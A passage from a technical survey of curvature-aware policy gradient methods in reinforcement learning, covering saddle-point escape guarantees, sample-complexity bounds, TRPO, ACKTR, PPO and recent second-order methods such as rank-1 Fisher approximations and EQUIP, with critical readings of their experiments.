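*Quasi-Newton Iteration in Deterministic Policy Gradient* suggests adding a multiple of the Fisher matrix instead. In the two-action example, adding 0.05F to the absolute curvature also limits the step to 2. But F shrinks along with the slope on the plateau, so the first step is still 0.68. The run takes 6 updates.

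A trust region is another way to limit the step. The update moves the parameters to the highest point of the quadratic model within a fixed distance of their current values, so it can use the Hessian with its original signs. Below s = 0.5, both the slope and the curvature are positive, so the highest point is at the upper edge of the region. With a radius of 2, the run takes 3 updates. TRPO, covered in a later section, limits the KL divergence instead of the distance between parameters.

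With many parameters, the absolute-curvature method divides the slope along each eigenvector of H by the absolute value of its eigenvalue. For J = pq, it moves from p = q = 0.3 to p = q = 0.6, whereas Newton's method moves to p = q = 0. The eigenvectors take a lot of computation to find for a large network.

Even this method makes no update at an exact saddle point, because the gradient it rescales is zero, and the same is true of the natural gradient. A trust-region update that maximises a quadratic model of J can leave a strict saddle, because the model's maximum within the region lies along a direction in which J curves upwards.

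## What does it cost to guarantee escape from saddle points?

Theorists count the sampled episodes an algorithm needs to guarantee escape, as a function of a tolerance ε. The best known bounds grow as 1/ε³, ignoring constants and logarithms, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about 8. The best standard methods that guarantee only a small gradient have bounds of the same order. However, some bad policies also satisfy the definition of a successful escape.

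### Two tolerances

An algorithm that learns from samples cannot make the gradient exactly zero. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, therefore define an approximate second-order stationary point by two tolerances:

‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ ε_g and λ_max(∇²J(θ)) ≤ ε_h,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The usual choice is ε_g = ε and ε_h = √(ρε). The constant ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes, so that moving a distance r changes it by at most ρr.

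The square root makes the two tolerances comparable. If the gradient is zero and J has curvature λ > 0 in some direction, moving a distance r in that direction raises J by at least λr²/2 − ρr³/6. This bound is largest at r = 2λ/ρ, where it equals 2λ³/(3ρ²). For λ = √(ρε), the guaranteed gain is ⅔ε^1.5/√ρ, and a gradient of length ε typically allows a gain of the same order.

With ε = 0, every local maximum is a second-order stationary point and no strict saddle is. But a high-order saddle also qualifies, because its Hessian shows no direction of improvement. A second-order stationary point is therefore guaranteed to be a local maximum only if every saddle is strict.

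With a positive ε, a strict saddle still counts as an approximate second-order stationary point if its curvature is below √(ρε). Ruling out a saddle with curvature λ therefore requires ε < λ²/ρ. A complexity of order ε⁻³ then grows as λ⁻⁶, so halving the curvature multiplies it by 64. One of the control saddles described earlier has an escape curvature of 0.0006. If ρ were 1, ruling it out would require ε below 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, and ε⁻³ would exceed 10¹⁹.

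Points on a plateau can also be approximate second-order stationary points. In the two-action example with rewards of 1 and 0.9, ρ is 0.0125. At s = 0.01, where the agent takes the worse action 99 per cent of the time, the slope is 0.00099 and the curvature is 0.00097. For ε = 0.001, the limits on slope and curvature are 0.001 and 0.0035, so this policy qualifies. For any ε below 0.0125, every policy with s below 10ε also qualifies.

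### Escape by noise

Near a strict saddle, gradient ascent multiplies any displacement along the escape direction by 1 + ηλ at each update, where η is the step size and λ is the curvature in that direction. If ηλ is 0.001, a displacement of 0.001 grows to 1 in about 6,900 updates. A displacement of exactly zero never grows, so the algorithm needs some noise to start the escape.

Policy gradient estimates are already noisy, but the noise must have a component along the escape direction. Zhang and colleagues guarantee this with two conditions. All rewards must have the same sign and an absolute value of at least m > 0, and the Fisher matrix must have no eigenvalue below some f > 0. The first condition makes |Q| at least m/(1−γ), and the second makes the score vary in every direction. For their basic gradient estimate g and any direction v of length 1, it follows that

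E[(vᵀg)²] ≥ m²f/(1−γ)⁴.

The condition on rewards is easy to meet, because adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. The algorithm estimates each gradient from two rollouts of random length, which avoids the bias from cutting off an infinite episode. It mostly takes small steps, with an occasional larger one to amplify the noise. In the proof, each cycle of about ε⁻⁵ updates raises J by about ε⁴ on average until the policy is approximately second-order stationary. Since J is bounded, about ε⁻⁴ cycles are enough, or about ε⁻⁹ updates in total.

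Yang, Zheng and Pan (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Finding Second-Order Stationary Points*, reduced this to order ε⁻⁴·⁵ for REINFORCE with a constant step size of order ε². They also assumed that at every θ, the gradient has norm at least ε, the largest eigenvalue is at least √(ρε), or θ is close to a local maximum around which J curves downwards in every direction.

Both results require unbiased gradient estimates. In practice, cutting episodes short biases the estimates, and actor-critic methods add the critic's errors. *On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) proves that policy gradient can still escape strict saddles in order ε⁻⁶·⁵ updates, each using one truncated episode. The paper's actor-critic version needs the same order of policy updates, with order ε⁻⁸ steps of critic learning in its inner loop.

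The Fisher condition is more restrictive than it looks. The network that Zhang and colleagues describe for their own test uses softmax activations in its hidden layers. The output of such a layer stays the same if all its inputs rise by the same amount, so the Fisher matrix has some zero eigenvalues at every parameter setting. These are harmless because J is also flat in the corresponding directions.

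A disconnected memory unit is a more serious exception. Such a unit has zero incoming and outgoing weights and can create a saddle in a recurrent network, as described in the section on linear control. Changing either set of weights alone does not affect the policy, so the score for these weights is zero in every episode. REINFORCE therefore never changes them, however noisy the returns are. Adding noise directly to the parameters would move them. The Hessian can also reveal the escape direction, because changing both sets of weights together affects the policy.

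### The cubic-regularised step

Methods that use curvature do not have to wait for noise to grow. Maniyar, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *A Cubic-regularized Policy Newton Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, adapt a method that Nesterov and Polyak published in 2006. Written for maximisation, each update chooses the step h that maximises

m(h) = gᵀh + ½hᵀHh − (M/6)‖h‖³,

where g and H are estimates of the gradient and Hessian. The cubic term keeps the step finite even where J curves upwards. If M is at least ρ and the estimates are exact, m(h) never exceeds the true change in J, so any step with m(h) > 0 is an improvement.

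At an exact strict saddle, g is zero, but the best step still has length 2λ/M along the direction of highest curvature.

On the plateau of the two-action example, the cubic step with M = ρ = 0.0125 raises the logit difference d by 0.48, whereas the Newton step goes downhill. At s = 0.5, where the Newton step is infinite, the cubic step is 2. Five cubic updates starting from s = 0.01 make the better action the more likely one.

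Until the algorithm finds an approximate second-order stationary point, each step raises J by about ε^1.5/√ρ, so it needs order ε⁻¹·⁵ updates. Each update needs a gradient accurate to about ε, which takes order ε⁻² episodes, and a Hessian accurate to about √(ρε), which takes order ε⁻¹ episodes. The total is order ε⁻³·⁵ episodes. The analysis assumes bounded costs and smooth action probabilities, but no condition on the Fisher matrix or the sign of the rewards.

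### Hessian-vector products instead of importance weights

Most of these episodes go into estimating the gradient from scratch at every update. Variance reduction avoids this by estimating the gradient accurately once and then tracking how it changes. In supervised learning, we can compute the gradients at the old and new parameters on the same examples, so most of the noise cancels in their difference.

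In reinforcement learning, the new policy would have produced different episodes. The usual correction multiplies each episode by an importance weight, the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. This ratio is a product over all the actions in the episode, so it can vary enormously. If actions come from a normal distribution and an update shifts the mean by 0.1 standard deviations at each of 500 steps, the variance of the weight is about 147. A shift of 0.2 raises it to about 500 million. Many convergence proofs assume that this variance is bounded.

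In *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points for Policy Optimization*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2023) avoid importance weights by using the fact that the change in the gradient over a step equals the average Hessian along the step multiplied by the step.

1. Once every ε⁻⁰·⁵ updates or so, estimate the gradient from a large batch of order ε⁻² episodes.
2. At the other updates, choose points on the line between the old and new parameters and run fresh episodes with the policy at each point. Use them to estimate the Hessian multiplied by the last step, and add the average to the previous gradient estimate.
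3. Find an approximate cubic step by gradient ascent on m(h), which needs only products of the Hessian with vectors.
4. Once the predicted gain falls below ε^1.5/(6√ρ), take one final step and stop.

No weights are necessary, because each episode comes from the policy at which the algorithm evaluates the Hessian. Nor does the algorithm ever store the Hessian. For an episode with probability p and gradient estimate g, the product of the estimated Hessian with a vector u is

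(uᵀ∇log p) g + ∇(gᵀu).

The first term multiplies g by a scalar. The second is the gradient of a scalar, and automatic differentiation computes this gradient in time proportional to the episode length times the number of parameters, as it does for an ordinary policy gradient.

The noise in each correction is proportional to the length of the step, which shrinks as ε does. This reduces the average number of episodes needed for the gradient to order ε⁻¹·⁵ per update, and the total to order ε⁻³. *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* combines the same ideas with its Hessian estimate for long episodes and also needs order ε⁻³ episodes in total. The paper describes its method as the first second-order method to use variance reduction without importance weights, but Khorasani and colleagues' algorithm did so earlier.

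The table compares the guarantees. All of them also assume bounded rewards and smooth action probabilities.

| Source | Way out of the saddle | Further assumptions | Order of episodes | Cost of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Sampling noise, occasional large steps | Rewards of one sign, positive definite Fisher matrix | ε⁻⁹ | 512 times |
| Yang and colleagues | Sampling noise | Positive rewards, positive definite Fisher matrix, strict-saddle landscape | ε⁻⁴·⁵ | 23 times |
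| Mu and Klabjan | Sampling noise, biased gradients | Noise along the escape direction | ε⁻⁶·⁵ | 91 times |
| Maniyar and colleagues | Cubic step | None | ε⁻³·⁵ | 11 times |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Cubic step, variance reduction | None | ε⁻³ | 8 times |
| *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* | Cubic step, variance reduction | None | ε⁻³ | 8 times |

For comparison, REINFORCE needs order ε⁻⁴ episodes just to find a point with a small gradient, and the best variance-reduced methods need order ε⁻³. Fatkhullin, Barakat and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods*, point out that ε⁻³ is optimal for general stochastic optimisation, even with access to higher derivatives. In this sense, escaping strict saddles does not increase the order of the number of episodes needed.

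Policy optimisation has more structure than the general problem, so a better order may be possible. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025) proves order ε⁻¹ for a method that reuses all past episodes. Its batch sizes suggest that ε there bounds the squared gradient norm, which would correspond to ε⁻² in the table's terms. The result covers only first-order stationary points. Importance weights can also be made safer without a Hessian. In *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient*, Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2024) keep them bounded with a "defensive" sampling scheme.

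The constants are too large for these theorems to guide training. Khorasani and colleagues' theorem guarantees a gradient of at most about 119ε, not ε. If sampled gradients have length at most 1, ρ is 1 and J can rise by at most 1, the theorem requires about 8 trillion episodes for the first gradient estimate alone in order to guarantee a gradient below 0.1 with 90 per cent probability.

### Guarantees of global optimality

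A second-order stationary point can still be a poor local optimum. Stronger guarantees need an assumption that rules out bad stationary points, such as weak gradient domination:

J* − J(θ) ≤ τ‖∇J(θ)‖ + ε′.

Here J* is the optimal value, τ is a constant and ε′ is an error that training cannot remove. Fatkhullin and colleagues use a version that holds when every eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix F is at least f > 0 and the advantage can be approximated using the score.

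By the performance difference lemma, the gap J* − J is the average advantage under an optimal policy, divided by 1−γ. The best least-squares fit to the advantage is (1−γ)wᵀ∇log π, where w = F⁻¹∇J is the natural gradient. If the score ∇log π has length at most G, the gap is at most G‖w‖ plus the error of the fit. Since ‖w‖ is at most ‖∇J‖/f, the inequality holds with τ = G/f.

Under this assumption, there are no bad saddles to escape when ε′ is zero, so the only benefit of using curvature is faster training. *Stochastic Second-Order Methods Improve Best-Known Sample Complexity of SGD* (Masiha, He and colleagues, 2022) proves that the cubic method gets within ε of the optimum using order ε⁻²·⁵ state-action pairs, compared with ε⁻³ for plain stochastic policy gradient. The cubic method needs order ε⁻⁰·⁵ updates, although each requires a large batch. A variance-reduced version needs order ε⁻²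 state-action pairs but again assumes that the importance weights have bounded variance.

The cubic method needs fewer samples than plain stochastic gradients but more computation. Masiha and colleagues estimate that the computation increases by a factor of order ε⁻⁰·⁵. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the method needs about a tenth as many samples but 10 times as much computation.

Fatkhullin and colleagues object to the large batches and to the computation needed to find each cubic step, which they put at order ε⁻³ operations per update. They match the ε⁻²·⁵ rate with a method that uses one episode per update and no second derivatives. It keeps a running average of past gradients, which would normally be out of date because the parameters have moved. To correct for this, it evaluates each new gradient at a point beyond the current parameters, in the direction of the last step. If J is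 quadratic, the errors in the old and new gradients cancel exactly. The method then takes a step whose length does not depend on the size of the average and decreases as training continues.

Their second method reaches ε⁻² by correcting the running average with a Hessian-vector product, using two episodes per update. Here curvature helps by reducing noise rather than by finding an escape direction. However, Fatkhullin and colleagues tuned the initial step size of every method on a simulated humanoid and found that the versions with Hessian-vector products did worse than the others. They suspect that the sampled products were much noisier than the sampled gradients.

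All of these global guarantees depend on the Fisher condition. Softmax policies violate it as they become deterministic, because F then goes to zero. Normal distributions with a fixed spread can meet it, but only if the network has no redundant parameters. With a small ε′, the inequality also rules out the bad local optima described earlier, so it cannot hold in problems that have them.

Masiha and colleagues nevertheless tested the cubic method on tabular softmax policies. In a cliff-walking gridworld, it reached the goal in all 64 runs, while plain stochastic policy gradient did so in 33 per cent and REINFORCE in 55 per cent. Plain policy gradient often stayed near the start for a long time, on what they describe as a flat plateau. With an entropy bonus, plain policy gradient also succeeded in every run, though more slowly.

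### Are the saddles strict?

Zhang and colleagues assume strict saddles to conclude that their algorithm finds locally optimal policies. Yang and colleagues make strictness a condition of their theorem and give a three-state problem as an example where it holds. The example has a strict saddle at the origin but doesn't meet the theorem's other conditions. J jumps from 0 to 0.24 at the point (1, 0), so it has no Hessian there. Outside the unit square, the printed formula for J is e^((‖θ‖²−2)/2)/√(2π), which curves upwards where the paper calls it strongly concave.

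Even the two-action softmax problem violates Yang and colleagues' landscape assumption. On the plateau, the slope and curvature are both below the assumption's tolerances, but no local maximum is nearby because J approaches its upper limit only as d goes to infinity. The assumption fails for the same reason where J is close to that limit.

Linear control is a clearer test case because theorists have located its saddles. Some of them are high-order, so we can't safely assume that saddles are strict in general. An algorithm that checks only the gradient and the Hessian could stop at a high-order saddle. The remedy described earlier, randomly changing redundant memory, requires knowing the structure of the controller.

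Experiments have not settled whether neural agents benefit from escaping saddles. Zhang and colleagues found that occasional large steps improved returns on a pendulum task, and that using a mix of positive and negative rewards lowered returns. This agrees with their theory, but larger steps could help for other reasons. Khorasani and colleagues report that their method outperformed six others on four simulated robots, and suggest that the others got stuck at saddles or local maxima on the Walker task. They scored each method by the lower end of a confidence interval for its average return, averaged over training. On Hopper, their method scored 891 and REINFORCE scored 264. Maniyar and colleagues' method also has a second-order guarantee but scored 74, so the guarantee alone cannot explain the improvement.

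The chain problem shows that even if all saddles were strict, that would not be enough. In the simplified version with 20 decisions and a probability of ¼ for each correct choice, the gradient has length about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ and the curvature is also negligible. The initial policy therefore counts as an approximate second-order stationary point for any practical ε. An ε small enough to exclude it would make ε⁻³ exceed 10³², whereas random exploration finds the reward after about 10¹² episodes.

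## Do curvature-aware methods train neural-network agents better?

Curvature-aware methods often outperform first-order methods in the papers that introduce them. It is much less clear whether they still do when tuning and computing time are equal, because the recent comparisons do not equalise both.

### When extra computation pays

The case for using curvature is strongest when data is slow to collect. Suppose a robot takes 100 seconds to collect the data for one update. Computing a first-order update takes 1 second and computing a curvature-aware update takes 10, but the curvature-aware method needs half as many updates. If the first-order method needs 1,000 updates, it takes 28 hours and the curvature-aware method takes about 15. In a simulator that collects the same data in 0.1 seconds, the first-order method takes 18 minutes and the curvature-aware method takes 84.

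This calculation assumes that using curvature halves the number of updates. Noise in the curvature estimate is one of several reasons to doubt that. Suppose the true curvature in some direction is 0.1 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.1. About 16 per cent of estimates then have the wrong sign, and an estimate of 0.01 makes a Newton step ten times too long. Collecting more data reduces the error, but the extra data offsets the saving from making fewer updates.

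A supervised learner can average curvature estimates over many updates, but an agent's estimates go out of date because each update changes its policy and the states it visits. *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients* (Huo, Dash and colleagues, 2026) tested an average that gave half its weight to the previous estimate of the Fisher matrix. Averaging sped up early learning on a simulated swimmer but made training less stable. On Hopper and Walker, it made learning slower and more variable.

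The matrices are also large. The policy network of a typical SAC agent for the Walker2d task has about 73,000 parameters, so its Hessian has 5.4 billion entries and takes up about 22 gigabytes. Hessian-vector products avoid storing the matrix, but each one takes longer to compute than a gradient.

Finally, most practical algorithms measure the curvature of a surrogate loss, and even a perfect estimate of that can be misleading about J.

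### TRPO's limit on policy change

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, the first curvature-aware method to become widely used with neural-network policies. Each update takes a natural-gradient step, as follows.

1. Collect a batch of experience with the current policy, and estimate the advantages and the gradient g.
2. Find the vector x that solves Fx = g, where F is the Fisher matrix. The method of conjugate gradients does this approximately in about ten iterations, each of which needs only the product of F with one vector.
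3. Multiply x by √(2δ/xᵀFx). To second order, this makes the KL divergence between the old and new policies equal to the limit δ, which is often 0.01.
4. Check the step on the batch. If the surrogate objective has not improved or the actual KL divergence exceeds δ, shorten the step and check again.

In the two-action example, the third step changes the logit difference d by √(2δ/(s(1 − s))), where s is the probability of the better action. For δ = 0.01, the change is 1.42 on the plateau at s = 0.01 and 0.28 at s = 0.5. The rewards do not appear in the formula, so doubling them leaves the step unchanged, unlike with the plain natural gradient.

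TRPO's limit on policy change made a difference in the original experiments. TRPO learned to balance a pole, swim, hop and walk forwards, while a natural-gradient method that used a fixed penalty on policy change instead learned only to balance the pole and swim.

The drawback is that each update takes more computation. Huo and colleagues point out that the conjugate gradient method needs several extra forward and backward passes through the network, and that users usually add the check in the fourth step because the method's precision is limited.

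### ACKTR and the layer-by-layer Fisher matrix

K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse published in 2015, avoids the inner loop by approximating F with a matrix that is easy to invert. It first drops the entries of F that link different layers, leaving one block per layer. For a single sample, the gradient with respect to a layer's weights is the outer product of the layer's inputs a and the derivatives e with respect to its outputs. The exact block is the average of the Kronecker product of aaᵀ and eeᵀ, which contains every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other. K-FAC instead averages aaᵀ and eeᵀ separately and takes the Kronecker product of the two averages.

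This approximation would be exact if aaᵀ and eeᵀ were uncorrelated. It saves computation because inverting the product only requires inverting its two factors. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the full block has 4.3 billion entries, while the two factors have about 131,000 in total. Inverting the factors takes roughly 8 million times fewer operations than inverting the full block.

*Scalable Trust-Region Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Kronecker-Factored Approximation* (Wu, Mansimov and colleagues, 2017) introduced ACKTR, which combines K-FAC with an actor-critic method and a limit on policy change. On Atari games and simulated robots, Wu and colleagues reported that ACKTR needed on average between a third and a half as much experience as earlier on-policy actor-critic methods, with at most about 25 per cent more computing time per step. If those figures are representative,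 ACKTR outperformed the first-order methods of its day given equal computing time as well as equal data.

### Why PPO displaced them

PPO appeared in the same year as ACKTR. It limits policy change by clipping, so it needs no Fisher matrix, conjugate gradients or line search. It also takes many gradient steps on each batch, whereas TRPO takes one. Schulman and colleagues wrote that TRPO does not work with networks that contain random noise, such as dropout, or that share parameters between the policy and the value function. In their tests, PPO matched or beat TRPO on nearly all the simulated robotics tasks.

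*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that most of PPO's advantage in reward over TRPO came from implementation details other than clipping, such as scaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. With the same details added, TRPO performed about as well as PPO. This complicates the earlier result, which seemed to show that clipping was as good as a natural-gradient step. PPO's popularity is therefore good evidence that it is simple and reliable, but it does little to show that curvature information is useless.

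### A Fisher matrix made from one vector

In January 2026, Huo and colleagues proposed an approximation to the natural gradient that takes much less computation. They replace the Fisher matrix with λI + ℓℓᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, λ is a damping constant and ℓ is a single vector made from the scores ∇log π. The Sherman-Morrison formula gives the inverse directly, so an update takes about as much computation as ordinary gradient ascent.

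They compared it with four versions of the same actor-critic method, trained with plain gradient steps, Adam, conjugate gradients, and K-FAC without ACKTR's trust region. The table shows the return at the end of training, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Plain gradient | Adam | Conjugate gradients | K-FAC | Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −86 | −88 | −93 | −171 | −94 |
| Cart-pole | 962 | 990 | 978 | 331 | 973 |
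| Pendulum | −2,116 | −5,731 | −190 | −1,161 | −2,226 |
| HalfCheetah | −1,672 | −646 | 1,766 | 513 | 2,936 |
| Hopper | 181 | 304 | 173 | 305 | 331 |
| Swimmer | 12 | 17 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
| Walker | 213 | 79 | 230 | 84 | 204 |
| Humanoid | 4,539 | 3,105 | 3,175 | 261 | 4,625 |
| Pusher | −434 | −568 | −441 | −1,086 | −408 |

The rank-1 method had the highest mean on five of the six larger tasks, the ones from HalfCheetah down. Some margins are small compared with the variation between seeds. On Humanoid, for example, it led plain gradient steps by 86, with a standard deviation of 274.

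However, a little algebra suggests that the gains have little to do with curvature. For a single sample with score ℓ and advantage A, the gradient is Aℓ. Multiplying it by the inverse of λI + ℓℓᵀ gives

Aℓ / (λ + ‖ℓ‖²),

which points in the same direction as the gradient. The matrix changes only the length of the step.

In the main experiments, ℓ is the average score over a batch of 1,000 samples. Write ℓᵢ and Aᵢ for the score and advantage of sample i, and g for the average of Aᵢℓᵢ, the usual gradient estimate. The update is then

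(η/λ) · (g − cℓ), with c = ℓᵀg / (λ + ‖ℓ‖²).

Because cℓ is the average of cℓᵢ, the bracket equals the average of (Aᵢ − c)ℓᵢ. This is an ordinary policy gradient with the number c as an extra baseline. If a poor critic makes the advantages too high or too low on average, the baseline removes much of the resulting noise. Many PPO implementations do something similar by shifting the advantages in each batch to average zero.

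Averaging the scores also makes ℓℓᵀ a poor estimate of F. The expected score is zero in every state, so the average score shrinks as the batch grows. With 1,000 samples, the expected value of ℓℓᵀ is a thousandth of F. The bias therefore grows with batch size, although Huo and colleagues state that it shrinks. With unlimited data, the method becomes plain gradient ascent with a step size of η/λ. Their convergence theorem does not establish a faster rate than plain policy gradient either, since both methods require order ε⁻⁴ trajectories.

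The table is more useful as a test of conjugate gradients, because the researchers were not promoting that method. Conjugate gradients beat Adam on six of the nine tasks and plain gradient steps on five. The largest improvements were on Pendulum and HalfCheetah, but the method did worse than Adam on Hopper. This is modest evidence that a natural-gradient direction helps on some tasks.

### Leaving out the hardest part of the Hessian

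*Second-Order Actor-Critic Methods for Discounted MDPs via Policy Hessian Decomposition* (Manivannan and Venkataraman, 2026) approximates the Hessian of J itself by dropping the cross terms, which describe how decisions at different times interact. It tests two versions. One keeps the outer-product and log-policy terms, weighted by advantages, and the other keeps only the log-policy term. These are the two Gauss-Newton approximations that Furmston and Lever analysed, combined here with a learned critic. An inner loop computes each step from Hessian-vector products, with damping to keep the step finite.

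The paper justifies dropping the cross terms by having the critic learn much faster than the actor, so that the critic barely moves during one actor update and its derivative with respect to the actor's parameters is approximately zero. But this removes the cross terms only by assuming that the critic stays fixed while the curvature is computed. A critic that tracks the policy closely must change whenever the policy does, and the cross terms measure that change.

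In the two-decision example J = pq, the Hessian comes entirely from the cross terms, so the approximate Hessian is zero when a perfect critic is held fixed. A critic that learns quickly therefore does not make the approximation accurate, though the approximation may still be useful.

The experiments used five seeds and compared both versions with REINFORCE and the natural gradient. On CartPole and LunarLander, the log-policy version learned fastest and the two-term version came second. These policies had one weight for each combination of state variable and action (8 parameters for CartPole and 32 for LunarLander), so they were not neural networks.

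For such policies, the second derivative of log π does not depend on the action, so the log-policy version uses the natural gradient's matrix with each state weighted by its value V(s). If most visited states have similar values, the two methods differ mainly in step size, and the faster learning could come from a better-tuned step rather than from more information about J.

On Reacher and Humanoid, the policies were neural networks and the improvements were smaller. The log-policy version learned Reacher faster than the natural gradient but varied more between runs, while the two-term version performed about as well as the natural gradient. On Humanoid, the two-term version and the natural gradient learned faster and more steadily than the log-policy version, which ended with a slightly higher return. Manivannan and Venkataraman attribute the variability to noisy curvature estimates. Both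 versions beat REINFORCE on every task, but so did the natural gradient, and the comparison did not include PPO or SAC.

### How EQUIP balances curvature

*Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, November 2026) introduced EQUIP, which adds curvature information to SAC. EQUIP adjusts only the actor gradient that SAC passes to Adam, leaving the actor's loss and the critics unchanged.

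The algorithm refreshes its curvature information at regular intervals, usually every 50 or 64 actor updates.

1. Take the current gradient and up to 31 recent ones, and turn them into a set of perpendicular directions.
2. Compute one Hessian-vector product for each direction. Together these give a matrix of at most 32 × 32 entries that describes the curvature of the actor loss within the chosen directions.
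3. Find the eigenvalues μᵢ of this small matrix and give each eigenvector the weight bᵢ = 1 − κμᵢ, where κ = Σμᵢ/Σμᵢ². Limit every weight to between ⅓ and 3.

Without the limits, this choice makes the weighted sum of curvatures, Σbᵢμᵢ, exactly zero. EQUIP uses the weights only if some curvatures are positive and others negative, and the weights reduce the imbalance by more than 10 per cent.

At every update, EQUIP then does the following.

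1. Multiply the part of the gradient along each eigenvector by its weight, and leave the rest of the gradient unchanged.
2. Rescale the weighted part so that a small step is still predicted to lower the loss by as much as the original gradient would.
3. Mix 30 per cent of this adjusted gradient with 70 per cent of the original.
4. Compare the estimated curvature along the mixed and original gradients. Pass the mixed gradient to Adam if its curvature is lower, and the original otherwise.

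For example, suppose two directions have curvatures of 3 and −1, and the gradient is (1, 1). Then κ = 2/10 = 0.2 and the weights are 0.4 and 1.2, so the weighted curvatures are 1.2 and −1.2. After rescaling, the adjusted gradient is (0.5, 1.5), and mixing gives (0.85, 1.15). The curvature term falls from 2 to about 0.85, while the predicted first-order improvement stays the same. EQUIP therefore uses the mixed gradient.

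A gradient-descent step brings nearby parameter settings closer together in directions of positive curvature and spreads them apart in directions of negative curvature. When the weighted sum of the curvatures is zero, these effects cancel and the volume of a small region stays the same to first order. Chen argues that too much contraction restricts exploration of the landscape and too much expansion makes training unstable.

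This argument does not show that exact balance is the best target, and rescaling and mixing disturb the balance, leaving the final gradient in the example with a weighted sum of 1.4 instead of 0. The comparison in the last step is more clearly justified, because if two updates have the same first-order improvement, a quadratic loss ends up lower after the one with less curvature. But that result applies to plain gradient updates with up-to-date curvature, whereas EQUIP passes its gradient to Adam and reuses old curvature estimates.

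The changes are also small by design. With the standard settings, the mixed gradient is at most about 8 per cent longer than the original and points at most 22 degrees away from it.

### What the EQUIP experiments found

Chen trained agents on six simulated robotics tasks for 300,000 environment steps, with ten seeds per method. The main measure was the average test return over all of training, so both fast learning and a good final policy raise the score. One baseline, projected saddle-free Newton, used the same procedure as EQUIP but weighted each direction by the inverse of its absolute curvature. The last column comes from a separate experiment that averaged the curvature over four batches of data instead of one.

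| Task | SAC | Saddle-free Newton | EQUIP | EQUIP, four batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6,434 | 6,486 | 6,767 | 6,182 |
| Walker2d | 1,152 | 1,289 | 1,538 | 1,564 |
| Ant | 950 | 949 | 1,003 | 929 |
| Humanoid | 641 | 639 | 693 | 599 |
| Swimmer | 38.5 | 38.3 | 39.1 | 38.7 |
| Pusher | −30.7 | −31.5 | −30.1 | −31.8 |

EQUIP had a higher mean than SAC on every task, but only the 34 per cent gain on Walker2d is large. If we treat the two groups of seeds as independent, the published confidence intervals imply a statistically significant difference at the 5 per cent level on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid, but not on the other three tasks. Saddle-free Newton, the more established way to use negative curvature, showed no clear improvement over SAC, except possibly on Walker2d.

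The results in the last column are hard to reconcile with the idea that EQUIP works by using accurate curvature. Averaging over four batches should make the estimates less noisy, but EQUIP's score fell on five tasks, and on four of them it fell below SAC's. Chen concludes that the simpler estimate is preferable. Some of the benefit may come from the noise itself or from a side effect of the procedure.

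In an experiment on Walker2d, Chen replaced the recent gradients with random directions, keeping only the current gradient at each refresh. In a network of this size, 31 random directions contain on average about 0.04 per cent of the squared length of a new gradient, so most updates should be very close to ordinary SAC updates. The method still scored 1,491, keeping almost 90 per cent of its gain over SAC. But on HalfCheetah, the same change lowered the score to 6,033, below that of SAC. Recent gradients may therefore matter on some tasks, but the source of the largest gain is unclear.

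The result on Ant depends on how often EQUIP refreshes its curvature estimates. The score of 1,003 comes from refreshing every 50 updates. The score drops to about 924 with a refresh every 64 updates, the interval the paper gives in its description of the baselines. The final return at that interval is 1,392, compared with SAC's 1,858.

Chen also tried to combine each curvature estimate with the previous one if the old and new directions overlapped by at least half. They never overlapped that much on HalfCheetah, Walker2d or Ant, and did so in fewer than 0.2 per cent of refreshes on the other tasks. Schneider and colleagues had found that the directions of highest curvature persist for hundreds of thousands of steps. The two findings are compatible because EQUIP builds its directions from individual noisy gradients instead of the leading eigenvectors of the full Hessian.

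Chen's comparison also included the variance-reduced cubic method of Khorasani and colleagues, a rare case of someone other than the inventors testing a second-order algorithm. The method did far worse than SAC on every task, with a final return of 206 on Walker2d compared with SAC's 2,220. However, this is not a fair test of curvature, because SAC reuses stored experience, which matters a great deal in such short runs, and Chen used settings the inventors had tuned for older versions of the tasks.

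### Kernel policies and predictive controllers

Second-order methods are easier to justify when the policy or the dataset is small. *Policy Newton Algorithm in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies a cubic-regularised Newton step to policies that have no fixed list of parameters. Such a policy scores an action in a given state by using a similarity measure, called a kernel, to compare that state-action pair with pairs from past experience.

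The space of possible policies has infinitely many dimensions, so the algorithm cannot form or invert a Hessian matrix. But the representer theorem guarantees that the best step is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the state-action pairs in the current batch. The algorithm therefore only needs to find one weight per pair, using conjugate gradients.

The size of the matrix now depends on the amount of data instead of the number of parameters. Ten episodes of 200 steps give 2,000 weights and a matrix with 4 million entries, which is easy to handle. A batch of 100,000 steps would give a matrix with 10 billion entries. The paper reports that, on a small asset-allocation problem and standard benchmarks, its method learned faster and earned higher rewards than first-order kernel methods and second-order methods with ordinary parameters. Its policies and scaling do not resemble those of a large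 neural network.

Model predictive control is another good setting for curvature-aware methods. The controller plans ahead with a model of the system and has relatively few parameters to tune. It must solve an optimisation problem for each decision, so reducing the number of training updates saves a lot of computation. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* tested its method on a simulated chemical reactor and reported faster convergence and better use of data than first-order methods. The method averages its Hessian estimates over time to cope with noise, which may be safer for a controller that starts out working well and changes slowly than for a neural network that learns from scratch.

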